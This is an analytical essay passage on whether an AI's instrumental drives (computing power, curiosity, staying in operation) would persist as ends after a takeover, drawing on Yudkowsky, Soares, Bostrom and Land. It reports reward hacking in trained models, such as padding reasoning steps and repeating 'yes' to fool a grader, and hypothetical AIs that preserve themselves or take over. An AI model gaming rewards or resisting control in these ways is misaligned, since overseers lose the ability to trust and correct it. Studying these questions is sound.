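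Similar things happen to language models. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for the right answer and for each reasoning step that another model judged correct. The model learned to write many useless steps, some just a word or an emoji, because it could always add another step for more reward but could solve each problem only once. It solved fewer problems than when it was rewarded only for right answers. The parallel is imperfect, because an emoji is not a means to anything and the judging model should not have rewarded it. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a closer case, in which a model that received more reward for thinking than for attempting a solution learned to think without solving.

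These failures were fixable. Gao and colleagues capped the reward for each step, or used only the difference between neighbouring steps' rewards, so that padding no longer increased the total. Ibarz and colleagues found that loopholes persisted only when the reward model was frozen. While judges were still comparing new clips, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common.

### From people's means to an AI's own drives

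When the model is applied to an AI's own drives, the summit stands for whatever purpose the AI still has, the camp for gathering computing power, and the bonus for a drive left over from training. The calculation is the same wherever the bonus came from. If the drive brings reward steadily and the purpose brings it rarely, an agent that maximises total reward will neglect its purpose, even though it would prefer one success to ten steps of gathering computing power. Evolution gives some reason to take the comparison seriously. Marklund and colleagues point out that biologists often explain inborn desires for food and play as means to reproduction that became ends because this sped up learning.

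The model also suggests how a drive could get through training unnoticed. An AI that stopped in the middle of a coding task to hoard computers would miss its deadline and score badly, so training would tend to weaken any drive strong enough to cause that. Training would not tend to weaken a drive that never interfered with the work, just as the bonus was harmless when the waits in the valley were short. Deadlines and budgets prevent an AI from staying at the camp for long. A takeover would remove those limits, along with the people who could give an exploit a low score.

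But a takeover would also make many purposes easier to achieve, which would make the trap less likely. If the mountaineer could leave the valley whenever she liked, a cycle would take three steps and appear to earn 7 per step, and the camp would not tempt her. Similarly, an AI that wanted diamonds could make them continuously once it was in control. The trap requires a purpose that even a very powerful agent could achieve only rarely or only once.

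It also requires the agent to be patient. The agent in the model cares only about its average over an endless future, which no single success can change. An agent that valued each step 10% less than the one before would leave the camp for the summit even with the long waits.

The mountaineer also can be in only one place at a time, while an AI with factories all over the solar system could serve its purpose and its drive at once, though the two would compete for matter and energy. In the model, every further step at the camp is worth as much as the last, so the best plan is all or nothing. An AI that wanted only a fixed margin of spare computers would build them and then pursue its purpose.

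The largest gap in the analogy is between a reward function and what an AI wants. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that fully maximises the reward it is given. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained systems need not turn out this way, because they may not come to care about reward. If Turner is right, a reward that mixes means with ends might never produce a drive for the means. A reward given only for finished work could still produce one, by the route that *AI 2027* describes. The theorems don't address how likely that is, because they concern what happens once an agent is maximising the wrong thing.

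## The view that means stay means and other goals decide the outcome

The mountaineer stayed at the high camp because a small bonus had made the camp attractive in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would probably not value its means for their own sake in this way. It would gather computing power, knowledge and security for as long as they helped it get what it wanted, and then use them up. Its terminal goals would determine what the future contained, and they might have nothing to do with power or knowledge.

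Bostrom reached much the same view in 2012. He argued that even an AI that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, possibly including people. Convergent instrumental goals therefore explain why such an AI would be dangerous, but not what it would do with the world.

### What the means reveal about the goal

*Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, begins with a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can guess that someone built them, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with many projects. But the traveller can't tell from them whether the builders wanted cars or computers. Similarly, someone who saw an AI collecting energy could predict a good deal about how it would gain control but very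 little about what it would make afterwards.

The AI's behaviour also wouldn't show that it liked collecting energy, just as hardly anyone who buys a plane ticket has a drive to buy tickets. Arbital adds that a separate drive for resources could get in an AI's way. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips but also liked owning metal might keep the metal instead of making it into paperclips.

### Doing the work of curiosity without the feeling

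In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who expect a superintelligence to turn out curious, fair or fond of beauty because these traits are useful. They start with curiosity, which in humans combines an impulse to investigate with pleasure in finding things out. Most people also approve of that pleasure, and feeling kinship with a curious raccoon takes further mental machinery. For a mind that wants something else, only the investigating is useful, and it can be done without humanlike curiosity.

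One way is to calculate the value of information, which is the result an agent can expect from its best decision with the information, minus what it can expect from its best decision without it. Suppose an odd-looking patch of ground has a 1% chance of hiding treasure worth 1,000, and digging costs 20. Without more information, the agent would expect to find 10 worth of treasure on average, which is less than the cost of digging, so it walks on and gets 0. With a scanner that showed for certain whether the treasure was there, it would dig only when it was. It would then gain 980 in 1% of cases, or 9.8 on average, so the scan is worth up to 9.8. If the treasure were worth only 15, the scan would be worth nothing, because the agent wouldn't dig whatever the scan showed.

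Curiosity seems most useful when nobody could have quantified the possibilities beforehand, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human instincts already contain rough estimates of what is worth investigating. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of soil, and not at all curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution tuned these reactions over a huge number of lives. Another sort of mind could estimate from past cases how often idle exploration proved useful, and set aside time for it. It might check every squawk, but check the soil only when that took little effort, and revise the policy as results came in.

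A feeling is harder to revise. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning. Students today often find the real explanation dull, although it is far more useful.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* addresses a related worry, that an AI interested only in paperclips would never study electromagnetism and so would fall behind more curious rivals. Anyone who raises this worry has noticed that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, and an AI that planned at least as well as that person would notice it too.

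I find this convincing as an account of what is possible, but in practice no mind could calculate the value of every piece of information it might look for. It would need shortcuts, and a learned sense that something is worth looking into might work rather like curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They expect AIs that investigate surprises to do so by some method that is neither human curiosity nor pure calculation, although they think a superintelligence would most likely end up using pure calculation.

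### Whether a mind would add curiosity or remove it

Suppose an AI wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, and someone tries to persuade it to adopt curiosity by describing how good discovery feels. The AI could correctly predict that it would be happy after the change and would never want to change back. But like Omohundro's chess robot, it would keep its present goal, because the change would mean fewer titanium cubes. For the same reason, a person would refuse a pill that would make them obsessed with titanium cubes, even if they knew they would be glad of the obsession afterward.

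The AI would have no practical reason to accept either if it already investigated whatever was worth investigating. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the offer to a drug that delights people whenever they open a car door. The drug wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and some people might stand in the car park opening and closing the door. They also draw a comparison with chess. A good player protects pawns because this usually helps to win, and gives one up when the sacrifice leads to checkmate. A player who loved pawns would hesitate over the sacrifice and play worse.

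The two players would make the same move in most positions and differ only where losing a pawn helps. For an AI, many of the situations that would reveal such a difference might arise only after a takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI that started out curious might get rid of its curiosity. A curious AI could waste time on useless puzzle games, and any AI with limited resources has a reason to waste less, whatever its goals. They add in a footnote that this pressure applies if the AI doesn't otherwise prefer to investigate in an emotional way. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another online supplement to their book, they describe an AI that has an impulse to investigate but no fondness for the impulse. It would probably conclude that it had outgrown the impulse and could reason explicitly about what to find out, whereas people tend to keep their curiosity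 because they are fond of it.

### Exploration, exploitation and a billion galaxies of cheesecake

Boredom seems useful too, since an agent that never tired of anything might never discover something better. Decision theorists study this problem as the tradeoff between exploration (trying options to learn how good they are) and exploitation (using the best option found so far).

A small example shows how the tradeoff works without boredom. One lever pays 5 every time. A new lever has a 10% chance of paying 10 every time and otherwise always pays 1. The first pull of the new lever pays 1.9 on average, which is 3.1 less than the old lever pays. But there is a 10% chance that every later pull will pay 5 more, which is worth 0.5 per later pull. With eight pulls left, counting the current one, the agent should try the new lever, and with seven it should not. If it tries the new lever, one pull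 is enough to learn which is better, and it then pulls the better one until time runs out.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try some. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to make every plausible kind of cheesecake once. When the expected improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

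Using up a galaxy on research would reduce the AI's cheesecake by only a billionth, so the research would be worthwhile if it made the rest more than about a billionth tastier. The AI would also investigate any technology with the slightest chance of helping, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it would suffer from having stopped exploring. An observer during the first million years might take it for the most curious being that had ever existed, but 99.9999999% of the galaxies would end up holding identical cheesecakes.

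They chose cheesecake for simplicity and don't expect any AI to want it. The example also depends on what they stipulate about the AI's values: each cheesecake counts according to how tasty it is, what counts as tasty doesn't change once the AI has learned it, and the thousandth identical cheesecake counts as much as the first. An AI that valued repeats less would keep varying the recipe, but variety would then be part of its goal. Some critics think boredom is useful to any mind, but if an AI had boredom only because it was useful, it would no longer need it once there was nothing better to find.

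Yudkowsky first made this argument long before large language models existed. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he ranked boredom with sympathy and consciousness as human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. By boredom he meant a fairly specific taste for novelty. Nobody minds breathing the same way all day or relying on the same rules of reasoning, but most people would mind playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Evolution gave people this taste because it made them explore, and they now value exploring for its own sake. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, a psychology paper, similarly suggests that for living things in general, seeking information matters so much to learning that it may have acquired a value of its own.

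A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, would have no taste for novelty. Yudkowsky expected it to put a lot of effort into research at first, then shift towards making paperclips by the best method it knew as new discoveries became less valuable. Aliens without human boredom might likewise spend their whole history replaying the most exciting level of their best video game. One reader objected that many people happily go bowling or play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, so Yudkowsky might be describing his own taste. If so, the liking for novelty varies even among humans, which makes it harder to assume that an AI would share it.

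In *Value is Fragile* (2009), published the same month, Yudkowsky concluded that human boredom was not "a grand universal" and that the vast majority of possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient. He used this to argue that value is fragile, because a mind with nearly all human values except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever.

### What language models might pick up in training

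Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every AI will calculate the value of information. They concede in one sentence of *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that language models may end up with some instrumental strategies among their terminal values, but this point plays a larger part elsewhere in their work.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Training gives Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. Sable then seeks knowledge partly for reasons other than solving its current mathematics problems, but not because it enjoys learning. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, they describe these tendencies as the seeds of strange preferences that nobody intended. Sable resembles the AIs in *AI 2027*.

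Even the imaginary AI that Yudkowsky and Soares use to show that a mind can work without happiness or pain has turned a means into an end. It wants 200 things, none of them humanlike, and one of them is code that uses memory elegantly. Training fixed this kind of instinct in place because it once helped with some other goal, and the AI has kept the instinct after outgrowing that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't predicting that a superintelligence would be built like this, but they evidently don't find the idea odd.

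Something similar happens to people within a single lifetime. Someone who drives to the supermarket only to buy food may become attached to the route after a hundred trips and miss it a little after moving to another city. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human brains often merge different kinds of value into a single sense that something is valuable. This closely resembles the conflation of reward and value in Marklund and colleagues' model, but it happens inside the learner.

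Arbital offers a possible explanation of why humans have a separate drive for curiosity. Our ancestors spent a very long time repeating whatever had been reinforced, and only later evolved the ability to choose actions for their consequences. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever worked, so AIs might acquire drives in the same way. But a language model can already reason about consequences before most of its reinforcement learning begins. If that ability is what stops means from becoming ends, language models might be better protected than our ancestors were. In the *AI 2027* account, the ability doesn't protect against this, because training gradually teaches the AI not to use it.

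### How much of the argument survives

A mind could still seek out useful information without feeling curious, and a mind that doesn't feel curious would still have no reason to add the feeling. But we can't conclude much from either claim about an AI that training has already made curious. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a similar jump from the orthogonality thesis to the expectation that intelligence and goals will be almost unrelated. Likewise, even if a capable mind can do without curiosity, the AIs that companies train may still have it.

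The claim that an AI would remove its curiosity is harder to defend. The titanium-cube AI refused to change its goals because the change would mean fewer cubes. An AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake could refuse to give up that desire because doing so would mean fewer discoveries. It would still want more efficient ways to investigate, but it would use the time they saved to investigate more. So the argument for removal works only if the AI regards curiosity as a tool and discovery has not become one of its terminal goals. The condition about fondness allows for this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most AIs to lack the fondness, because it takes extra machinery even in humans, but this is a guess about how future AIs will work.

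They are more confident that whatever mixture an AI ended up with would not resemble the human one. An AI that training had rewarded for exploring might develop its own instincts about what was worth knowing, and these would very probably differ from human curiosity. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, they say that if it got bored at all, different things would bore it. They compare this with the many ways living things have solved the same problem. For example, mammals grind food with their teeth, while birds use a gizzard and swallowed stones.

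Yudkowsky and Soares think a language model can learn to predict curious people without becoming curious. If so, learning from an enormous amount of human writing needn't make language models an exception. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they compare the model to an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She wouldn't become drunk in the process, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. The comparison is less helpful for drives such as curiosity, because being curious needn't make anyone worse at predicting curious people. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that machinery a model uses to represent human feelings might turn out to be useful for other things, and that the AI might then have feelings of its own.

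Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the mixture of goals would be alien, this doesn't show that means stay means. Agent-4's drives in *AI 2027* are not very human either, and an AI could want information for its own sake in an inhuman way and still cover the Earth in particle colliders. Once Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some means become ends, they disagree with *AI 2027* mostly about how many do, and how much of the future the AI would devote to them. If elegant code were one goal among 200, the AI might not devote much of the future to it. But if most of the 200 had started out as ways of getting power or knowledge, the future might look much like the one in *AI 2027*.

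### What would fill the future instead

Yudkowsky and Soares are at least as pessimistic as *AI 2027*. They strongly expect that superintelligence, if anyone builds it soon, will cause human extinction. Their best guess, held less confidently, is that it would not be conscious. They describe AIs that turn everything into a lifeless wasteland and eventually consume themselves "to add one last point to their tally". On this view, the satellites and laboratories that the AI in *AI 2027* wants for their own sake would eventually become material for something else.

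It is hard to say which goals would decide the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real preferences of AIs to be extremely complex and only loosely related to the aims of training. Almost any strange future would fit their view, so it is harder to test than *AI 2027*, which names the drives it expects.

An AI could still spend nearly all its resources on means. Bostrom imagined an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if the AI had no better use for its resources, it would keep acquiring more and checking again. Arbital gives the example of an AI that wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and builds fortresses around the button and stores energy to keep them in repair. Someone who saw only the first AI's computers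 or the second's fortresses might reasonably conclude that the AI valued them for their own sake.

The goal therefore determines how much of the future would consist of means. An AI with a goal that can use any amount of matter, such as making diamonds, would leave less and less matter for anything else. An AI with a goal that is easy to achieve but impossible to be completely sure of could use almost all the matter in the universe for precautions.

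### The coding AI's habits as means

Suppose the AI trained on long coding and research tasks ends up wanting only one thing for its own sake, which is for programs to pass their tests. It reserves spare computing power, investigates unfamiliar systems and keeps itself running because these help programs pass.

After a takeover, this AI would need less computing power in reserve because fewer things could go wrong. But it might still fill the solar system with computers, because programs need computers to run on. Almost all of these computers would run the shortest possible programs on the easiest possible tests.

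The AI would keep doing research as long as the results could help more programs pass. At first it might do a huge amount of research into energy and chip design, perhaps more than an AI driven by curiosity alone would, because the gains would apply to every program it ever ran. But Bostrom noted that an AI without rivals would have no arms races to win, and might avoid technologies that could threaten its own stability. The AI would stop doing research once the expected gains no longer justified the resources used. If it had stored scans of human brains, it would keep them only while they might still affect a decision, and would then reuse the storage.

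An AI that valued its own operation only as a means to running tests would protect itself and keep backups while it had programs left to run. When usable energy ran low, it would shut down its defences, then the parts that did its planning, and use the energy this freed for a last batch of tests. If it also valued its operation for its own sake, it would save some of that energy to keep itself running.

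## The view that persisting drives would carry something of worth

Some people think it would be partly good news if drives to learn and explore persisted. Learning and exploring help with almost any goal, but people also want them for their own sake. An AI that ran the shortest possible programs on the easiest possible tests until its energy ran out would leave a future that hardly anyone could value. An AI with a lasting drive to learn would move on from easy tests, because it would soon have nothing left to learn from them.

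An AI's persisting drives might produce part of what Yudkowsky describes as a good future. In *Value is Fragile*, that future has sentient beings with varied, enjoyable experiences, along with learning, discovery and free choice. More recently, Yudkowsky has spoken of conscious beings who care about one another and have fun. A drive to learn would directly supply some of this, but it is less obvious that it would bring consciousness or caring.

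### Successors and paperclip maximisers

People who hold this view can still call it an atrocity for AIs to kill everyone, but they think it matters a great deal what kind of AI would be left. It might be a paperclip maximiser or a successor species, meaning AIs that grew out of models trained on human culture, went on learning from experience and found broadly humanlike things rewarding. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people should not mind if machines replaced them, because competition would push human and machine minds toward the same best design. The more modest view here is that replacement would be a loss, but a much smaller one if the replacements were a successor species.

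One thought experiment quantifies this with a choice between two buttons. The first button pauses AI development for thirty years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people. The survivors would never rebuild an industrial civilisation, because the easily reached fossil fuels would be gone. The second button continues AI development, with a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone and then settle the universe. Trillions of AIs would then enjoy a future 70% as valuable as the one humans would have had.

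A steady population of 580 million people on Earth would live a total of about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years over a million years. A low estimate of what the universe could support is 10³⁴ years of life, so the survivors of the war would get almost none of the possible value. If a full human future is worth 1 and each button leads to one unless its disaster happens, the first button is worth about 0.85 and the second is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

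The person who devised this choice would press the second button if the AIs would be successors and the first if they would be paperclip maximisers. But these numbers favour the second button even with paperclip maximisers, because its 10% risk is lower than the first button's 15%. It is then worth 0.9. The 70% figure makes more difference to how much risk would be acceptable. The buttons are equally good when the chance of a takeover is 15% with paperclip maximisers, or 50% with successors.

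The 70% is a personal judgement, deliberately tilted in humanity's favour. It is fairly high partly because our own descendants would change too. Someone from 1500 would find today's society strange and offensive, but it isn't worthless. On a simple count of lives, even successors worth 1% would far outweigh the survivors of a war. The inventor of the buttons is wary of that reasoning because it would justify almost any successor just because the universe is big.

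### Why a paperclip maximiser might be unlikely

People who expect something like a paperclip maximiser usually model a capable AI as a predictive network combined with a search through possible plans. Neither part is inherently kind, since developers can train a predictor that isn't, and search programs play superhuman chess without any notion of kindness. The harder the search optimises for a goal, the more it exploits accidental features of how the goal is represented, until the result makes no sense to a person.

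Research on neural networks has weakened the idea that AI minds would be completely alien. Separately trained models often learn similar internal representations, even when their tasks and types of data differ, and researchers can translate between some of these representations without matched examples. Image classifiers were once notorious for mistakes people wouldn't make, such as taking an apple for a dog because of a little added noise. Researchers have since trained classifiers that are harder to fool. When noise does make one of them misread a handwritten digit, the altered digit often looks more like the wrong answer to people too.

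Two minds can understand the same world and still want different things. Networks with similar representations use them differently depending on the training task. A company could also attach a crude goal to a strong predictor and a strong search. The resulting AI might value intelligence only as a means. It might never have been able to create itself, but it could still exist because the company's engineers would have built it.

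### Tests for a successor

To judge whether current methods would lead to successors or to something worthless, one can break Yudkowsky's short description into parts and guess at each. The inventor of the two buttons did this, and advised readers to take the results seriously but not literally:

| Would the AIs… | Estimate |
|---|---|
| be conscious? | 80% |
| exist as separate minds? | 90% |
| care about one another, if they wanted to have fun? | 99% |
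| get bored? | 90% |
| avoid wireheading (triggering their own reward directly instead of earning it)? | 80% |
| keep choosing new things to learn? | 90% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 46%, which the inventor lowered to one in three because the list leaves things out. The inventor gave a sense of free will even odds but didn't think a good future required it. If AIs that failed the tests would leave nothing of value, a one-in-three chance of a future worth 70% has an expected value of about 23%. In the button example, the acceptable risk of a takeover then falls from 50% to about 20%, not far above the 15% that would be acceptable if the AIs were certain to be paperclip maximisers.

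The same method gives a 4 in 10 million chance that the AIs would fail every test, which is much too low. It uses a 1% chance that they would not care about one another, but that figure assumes that they want to have fun, and in this case they don't. Leaving out that figure raises the result a hundredfold. The calculation also treats the failures as independent, although a single cause, such as one crude goal that controls everything the AIs do, could produce most of them. If the failures always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 10%. An AI could also pass several tests and still build nothing but paperclips.

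### Caring and having fun

Boredom, wireheading and learning are the tests most relevant to drives formed by reinforcement. On this account, a few inborn rewards, such as warmth and food, train people to find many other things rewarding, so they learn most of their behaviour because it is useful. Even the wish for children may be largely learned this way, as falling birth rates suggest. If so, AIs that had to solve similar problems might resemble people in more ways than their makers intended.

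Video games offer some evidence about what people enjoy for its own sake. People play them alone for hours with no prospect of money, mates or status, and sometimes give up all three to keep playing. Games seem to appeal to the drives that lead people to acquire skills. An AI that had to acquire skills might have similar drives, and so might like to play.

Boredom would then be more like a setting of the whole system, tied to how fast it is learning, than like a taste for fat. A language model can get stuck repeating a word, because each repetition makes another more likely. A working agent needs something like boredom to break such loops, both within a sentence and over weeks of fruitless work. It also benefits from exploring more when it has stopped learning.

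This is a good reason to expect AIs to avoid repetition, but a weaker reason to expect them to mind it. Many computers have a timer that restarts a program when it hangs, and no one thinks the timer feels boredom. The exact form of the drive also matters, because an AI that sought whatever it found hardest to predict might watch random static forever, avoiding repetition but learning nothing.

Wireheading would undermine the view even more, because an AI that could trigger its own reward would not need to learn or play. Any planner that aims only at reward has reason to wirehead, since tampering with the reward counter is usually easier than doing the work. People can plan to obtain heroin, but most have learned to fear what it would do to the rest of their lives. An AI might learn a similar aversion from long tasks with checkable results, because cheating on an early step would spoil the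 later ones.

Some cheating starts as a harmless-looking habit. In one training project, a model graded by another model began by occasionally repeating the word "yes" and ended up filling its answers with it to make the grader answer yes. Catching the habit early can stop the strategy from developing, but it won't stop a planner clever enough to find the strategy without forming the habit first. Developers meet this problem early and have to solve it before their agents are much use, which is some reason for hope. But they only need to solve it well enough for the agents to do their work, and an AI that had taken over would have far more opportunity to tamper with its reward.

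The argument that AIs would care about others depends on the argument that they would want fun. An AI with backups would lose little when one of its copies was destroyed, so it would have little practical reason to mourn. Human grief goes beyond practical loss. When someone dies after a long illness, friends who had stopped expecting anything from them still miss them. The argument is that AIs that wanted fun would want company, and since players leave games in which they are treated badly, playing together would require some concern for everyone involved.

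This kind of concern could be shallow. A powerful AI that lost a playmate could make another, and might look after its playmates only as long as they amused it. It would also have no particular reason to play with people, who would be slow and fairly weak opponents.

### Whether boredom and curiosity are arbitrary

Yudkowsky's critics argue that boredom helps solve a problem every capable agent faces, how to explore, and so is not a quirk of human evolution. Fruit flies and coast guard searches both use a pattern of many short moves and an occasional very long one, called a Lévy flight. It can be an efficient way to find scattered targets, though how efficient depends on how they are scattered. If human boredom roughly approximates the best way of exploring, a superintelligence should approximate it more closely, and so have a better sort of boredom.

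One of the critics goes further and argues that even a future with a paperclip maximiser might contain more of value than all of history to date. To make as many paperclips as possible, the maximiser would have to solve hard mathematical problems, invent new technologies and study its own history, which includes ours. It might also play games to prepare for meeting aliens or for a rebellion by part of itself. Someone could write more interesting books about its life than humanity has written so far. The critic still thinks that a future with an AI that shared human values would be much better.

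Yudkowsky replied that there might be nobody to see any of it, and would certainly be nobody to enjoy it. The critic answered that the AI would still have something like sight, and perhaps something like happiness, if happiness is a signal of progress that a mind combines with its other signals. Yudkowsky thought this misunderstood happiness. People confused about consciousness tend to define it as some simple mechanism. Simple mechanisms are often useful to almost any agent, so these definitions make consciousness look just as widely useful. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish that the AI would feel nothing. Nobody knows why humans have feelings, so it is hard to be very confident that a quite different mind would lack them.

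The paperclip maximiser might also run out of problems to solve. A defender might hope that undecidable mathematical problems, which no single procedure can solve in every case, would keep it busy forever. But it would need to solve only the cases that kept it from making more paperclips, and it could often find a way around those.

In games, beginners have few coherent strategies and intermediate players have many, but near-perfect players may have very few again. Computers have worked out perfect play for some chess endgames, and many of the moves look arbitrary even to experts. Players who know how to exploit the faults in *Elden Ring*, a video game designed to challenge skilled players for hours, can finish it in less than seven minutes, partly by twitching on the spot. Such solutions are interesting to discover but not to repeat, and the AI in control of the universe might have nothing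 left to do but repeat solutions it has already found.

Rivals would make it harder for an AI to settle into a routine, because they could keep changing the problems it faced. Among animals, boredom seems to occur in species that have to learn. It affects parrots, dogs and humans, which tend to have large brains, long lives, few offspring and varied surroundings. Spiders and sea urchins, whose species adapt mostly through natural selection, show no sign of it. One of Yudkowsky's critics concluded that powerful minds would have to keep learning as long as competition continued, and would therefore dislike repetition.

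Competition doesn't reliably favour intelligence, though. When programs compete for scarce memory and processing time, small, fast programs that copy themselves often beat more sophisticated ones, because thinking uses more of these resources than it gains. And a single AI that had taken over would have no competitors unless it met aliens or its own distant copies developed different goals.

### Nick Land and the drive toward intelligence

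The philosopher Nick Land makes the stronger claim that the growth of intelligence is the only goal an advanced mind could have in the long run. Pollack quotes the main passage from Land's *Against Orthogonality* in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land accepts that almost any goal requires self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity. Bostrom treats these as means to almost any goal, but Land claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land also claims that nature has never produced a terminal value except by "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning the overgrowth of something that began as a means.

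Pollack thinks Land's claim about nature may be true. Justice, loyalty and love might all have begun as aids to passing on genes. But Pollack objects that Land can't know that there are no purposes beyond nature, and that if there are none, people are free to choose their own goals, including the health and happiness of human societies. Land's argument also has a gap, because if love is a means that became an end, then such ends can be quite unlike a desire for more intelligence. The history Land describes produced many different values, so it is better evidence that means become ends than that one of them must win.

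Land argues for putting intelligence first by changing a familiar example in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land thinks he should take it, because refusing would mean trusting something above intelligence as a guide to what is right. But Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out which changes to his values he would regret.

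*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay influenced by Land, rests the claim on competition instead. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a mind kind to humans, but argues that keeping a crude goal would put an AI at a disadvantage. As its understanding of physics improved, the AI would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that pursued power directly. Unlike claws, which help an animal in one way of life, intelligence helps in nearly all of them, so minds that valued intelligence for its own sake should, it argues, eventually win.

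The essay's best evidence for its claim that intelligence changes the goals it serves is what humans have done with the desires evolution gave them. The urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the desire for status has helped to produce rockets and abstract mathematics. But humans still want food, sex and gossip, so they have added new goals more than they have replaced the old ones.

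Keeping a crude goal could also take very few resources. A patient paperclip maximiser could store a description of a paperclip, spend a billion years gaining power exactly as its rivals did, and make no paperclips until it had finished. It would only occasionally have to restate the description in terms of its latest physics. One reader of the essay also pointed to ants, which flourish without much intelligence, and suggested that small AIs that copied themselves and changed quickly might outcompete very clever ones.

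The essay considers lock-in the strongest objection to its view. An AI with a crude goal might win once and then prevent anyone from competing with it again. The essay replies that keeping control permanently would take great intelligence, since the AI would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. That may well be true, but an AI could do all of this as a means to its crude goal, like the one that builds fortresses around a single button. The essay says its view would be weakened if self-modifying systems protected arbitrary goals, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that aimed at intelligence.

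Even if Land is right about what advanced minds would want, the result might not be good. One defender of the position has called a universe of growing intelligence the only process we know of that can create new value. When asked, the defender defined "value" as interesting things, as judged by the most intelligent agent available. By that standard, a takeover by the most intelligent AI would almost certainly count as good, because the AI would be judging its own work.

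Effective accelerationism, a movement that favours rapid technological progress, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) trace life to a process in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and so preserves and copies itself. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* quotes the movement's aim of following the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy. The movement has no special attachment to biological life, and its supporters have argued that unconscious AIs would lose out to conscious ones.

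That last claim, if true, would remove one of the main worries about successors, but it needs evidence that consciousness does something unconscious machinery couldn't do as efficiently. The appeal to physics adds little support. Stars also turn useful energy into waste heat, but people don't conclude from this that they should want more stars. Even if the universe does tend toward bigger civilisations, people could reasonably prefer a smaller one with better lives.

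### The three drives

Suppose the AI trained on long coding and research tasks takes over with all three of its habits turned into drives. The drive for computing power would have the least worth by itself. If Land is right, the AI would use its new computers to design better ones and improve its own thinking, rather than leave them idle. But the value of this would depend on what else the computers ran. They might support trillions of conscious minds that enjoyed one another's company, or one enormous mind that designed computers very well but felt nothing.

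The drive for information offers the most hope. An AI that liked investigating unfamiliar systems would get bored with easy tests and move on to harder programs, then perhaps to physics, biology and history. It might even keep living things alive instead of storing scans of them, because a living forest or city would keep doing things the AI hadn't predicted. But an AI that was curious about people could still experiment on them. And since it learned its curiosity from broken software, it might have little interest in poems.

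The drive to stay in operation is harder to assess. The blogger Freestone argues that self-perpetuation is the nearest thing to a real goal in nature, because anything that fails at it disappears before it can do much else. One example is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium releases a signalling molecule, which builds up when the bacteria are crowded together, as they are inside the squid, and triggers them to glow. The glow hides the squid's outline against the night sky, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar in return. This ingenious way of staying alive requires no understanding or enjoyment.

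Freestone is not reassured by the idea that AIs would share this goal with living things. Freestone thinks an AI more capable than humans would very probably kill us, because we could offer it nothing like the sugar the squid gives its bacteria or the light they give in return. The drive to stay in operation would also preserve the AI's other traits, whatever they were. A curious, sociable AI would have billions of years to learn and play, but a joyless AI that built computers would have just as long.

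## The view that training need not produce such drives

A drive to stay in operation could preserve an AI's other traits for billions of years, but only if training had produced the drive. Some philosophers think the case for expecting training to do so is weaker than it looks. Their criticism focuses on a group of mathematical results called the power-seeking theorems. The theorems concern power only as a means, and their conclusions are narrower than the claim that advanced AI would seek power, which people sometimes cite them to prove.

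### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They wanted to know what optimal policies for different rewards have in common.

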